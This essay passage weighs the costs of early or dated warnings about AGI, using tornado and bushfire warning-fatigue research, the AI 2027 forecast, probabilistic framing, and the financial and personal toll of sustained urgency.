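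The pair described their method in more detail a year later in *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes* (Sutter and Simmons, 2010). They used records of almost 21,000 tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and calculated, for each one, what share of the warnings in the same state over the previous 12 months had been false. This time, an increase of one standard deviation in that share, about 12 percentage points, went with 10% more deaths and 9% more injuries. The estimate rests on few storms, because only 347 of the tornadoes killed anyone and 41 caused half the deaths. It is also indirect, since casualty records don't show whether the victims had ignored a warning.

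Surveys that ask people what they did give conflicting results. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of severe weather. Each extra percentage point in a county's false alarm rate was associated with about 2% lower odds that a resident had taken protective action. Yet 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, when more than half of the warnings in most areas were false alarms. It is hard to see how false alarms could have made people complacent if they hadn't noticed them, and the team urged caution about the result.

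In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found no such loss of response. They surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and matched the answers to county records. Respondents guessed that 39% of local warnings were false, but the true figure averaged nearly 88%. A county's actual rate did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action. After a false alarm, 58% expected to be more likely to heed the next warning, while 38% expected to second-guess it.

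These results conflict with the earlier survey. Trainor and colleagues estimated that ten extra percentage points of false alarms would cut the odds of acting by about 18%. Within their margins of error, Lim and colleagues' data are consistent with a cut of at most about 3% in one pair of surveys and 6% in the other. However, Lim and colleagues relied on people's memories of what they had done, and studied one region at one time.

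According to *Crying Wolf*, the risk-communication expert Peter Sandman also changed his mind. He once thought the cry-wolf effect was weak, because people understand that a false alarm is a much smaller problem than a disaster without a warning. By 2011 he maintained that people shrug off warnings after too many have come to nothing. On balance, false alarms probably reduce trust somewhat, but a few of them don't destroy it.

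Tornado warnings also differ from warnings about AGI. The National Weather Service issued about 3,500 a year in the period Sutter and Simmons studied. They lasted 41 minutes on average, and officials could soon check whether a tornado had come. With so many warnings, residents can learn that most are false and that sheltering is still worthwhile. AGI will arrive only once, if at all, so nobody can learn from past arrivals how often warnings about it come true. Warnings about AGI also come from many people with different views, and the public may blame all of them for the mistakes of the most careless.

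### Warnings with and without a date

Australian bushfires are a somewhat closer comparison. Authorities warn about them every year, but a major disaster happens only once every ten or twenty years. Mackie (2013), in *Warning Fatigue*, argued that earlier research had found little fatigue because it focused on disasters that strike quickly. She interviewed residents of at-risk areas and then tracked their fatigue through the 2011–12 fire season.

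Warning fatigue was highest at the start of the season and then fell. Bushfire CRC's *Warning fatigue is not a myth* connects the early fatigue to media reports during the winter, which had tired people of the message before the official warnings began. The reports had this effect even though they named no day for a fire and so could not be proved wrong. The later fall in fatigue suggests that a weary audience can start listening again.

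A dated warning has the opposite problem. Toby Ord expects the *AI 2027* scenario to damage its authors' reputation, and perhaps that of everyone who worries about AI, if 2027 passes without incident, because so many media outlets reported the year as a firm prediction. Ord remarks that most people treat a named year as the moment when they can start complaining, though forecasters may hope the public will take it as a median.

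A reader of Ord's essay thought the team should have chosen 2029 or 2030 for the scenario. One of its authors replied that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that changing a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. Someone else argued that warning people about an early date can be prudent even if that date is less than 50% likely to be right.

Forecasters lose more trust over a missed date when they seemed more confident about it. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be sound or a hype merchant, and that hype merchants' dates come true 20% of the time. If she took the forecast to mean a 90% chance of AGI in 2027, her trust should fall from 50% to 11% when AGI doesn't arrive that year. If she took it to mean a 40% chance, her trust should fall only to 43%. Media outlets that report a probability as a firm prediction can therefore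 cause much of the loss of trust.

Since November 2026, when the team's own forecast moved to 2027, it has had more to lose if AGI doesn't arrive that year. It can no longer explain a miss by saying that 2027 was only the most likely year.

Forecasters can avoid part of this dilemma by giving probabilities. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn found that people were more likely to trust and follow winter weather warnings that came with a probability, as reported in Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). The paper *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* likewise argues that compliance falls most when people see alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing, and it recommends presenting alerts as signs of raised risk.

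Ord suggests telling the public that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. The 2040 forecast could still turn out wrong, but this wording doesn't invite ridicule in 2028 if transformative AI hasn't arrived by then. It may be too mild for campaigners. One commenter on the 2025 post argued that hedged language rarely produces urgent political action, and that only technical people would object to overconfidence. That would be a good reason to sound certain if campaigners had to persuade the public only once, but they will have to do it again if AGI comes late.

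### Money and working time

A warning costs something even if everyone keeps trusting it. Sutter and Simmons estimated that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings, time worth about $3 billion, or nearly seven times the value they put on the lives tornadoes took. This overstates the disruption, because it counts everyone in a warned county, including people who carried on as normal. The warnings may still have been worth it, since tornadoes had become far less deadly than in the 1920s, before there were warnings.

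In 2007 the Weather Service began warning the area near a storm instead of the whole county. In tests, this had cut the warned area by 70% to 75% while still covering the people at risk. Warnings about AGI could be targeted in a similar way. An engineer with the right skills can do something useful this year, but telling a whole university that time is short will disrupt many people who can't do anything useful that soon.

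Money spent early can't earn a return. At 5% a year after inflation, $1,000 saved in 2026 would grow to about $2,500 by 2045. If AGI arrives then, spending the money in 2026 will have been better only if each dollar was at least two and a half times as useful as a dollar spent in 2045. Money that helped to build a field may well have been that useful, but money for an emergency campaign about the models of 2026 probably won't have been.

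Expecting AGI too soon can also lead people to give up slower projects. In 2020, Ord decided that there wasn't time to write a second book. If he had begun one then, it would have had its effect by about 2025.

A warning also harms other people if it leads governments to hold AI back. Opponents of regulation compare this to nuclear power, where they think exaggerated fears delayed clean energy for decades. If AGI is far off and would have been safe, patients who could have benefited from better AI would be among those harmed by a long pause, and most of them would have had no say in it.

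### Living in an emergency

Sustained urgency is also hard on the people who feel it. *Cutting AI Safety down to size* describes how easy it is, when thinking about AI's abilities every day, to become "more and more scared and convinced that doom is almost certain", as its writer had felt since moving into AI safety. One account can't show how common the experience is. But the fear it describes comes from constant exposure rather than new evidence, so it can distort people's forecasts as well as make them unhappy. The writer didn't think action required such certainty, since a 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe seemed enough reason to try to pause AI.

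Fear can also stop people from acting. After the Black Saturday fires of 2009, Australian authorities added a top category, "catastrophic", to their fire danger ratings. One resident told Mackie that the word raised anxiety to an unproductive level and left people feeling "completely disabled". The person who proposed that worriers ease off in 2028 was similarly concerned about needless suffering.

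In 2022 Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, asked what people should change in response to an "emergency" such as AI risk. Her questions included how long the emergency would last and how well people knew what to do about it. Going without sleep makes sense when the next few hours will decide the outcome, but not during a decade of work on a problem that requires careful thought.

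Suppose one researcher works 30% harder than normal and burns out after two years, while a colleague keeps to a normal pace. She produces 2.6 years' worth of work, and her colleague overtakes her a little over seven months after she stops. Ord's dates give only about a 10% chance that transformative AI will arrive before then. Someone who shares the *AI 2027* team's current forecast has a much better reason to work that hard, but she should decide beforehand when she will slow down if the forecast turns out to be wrong.
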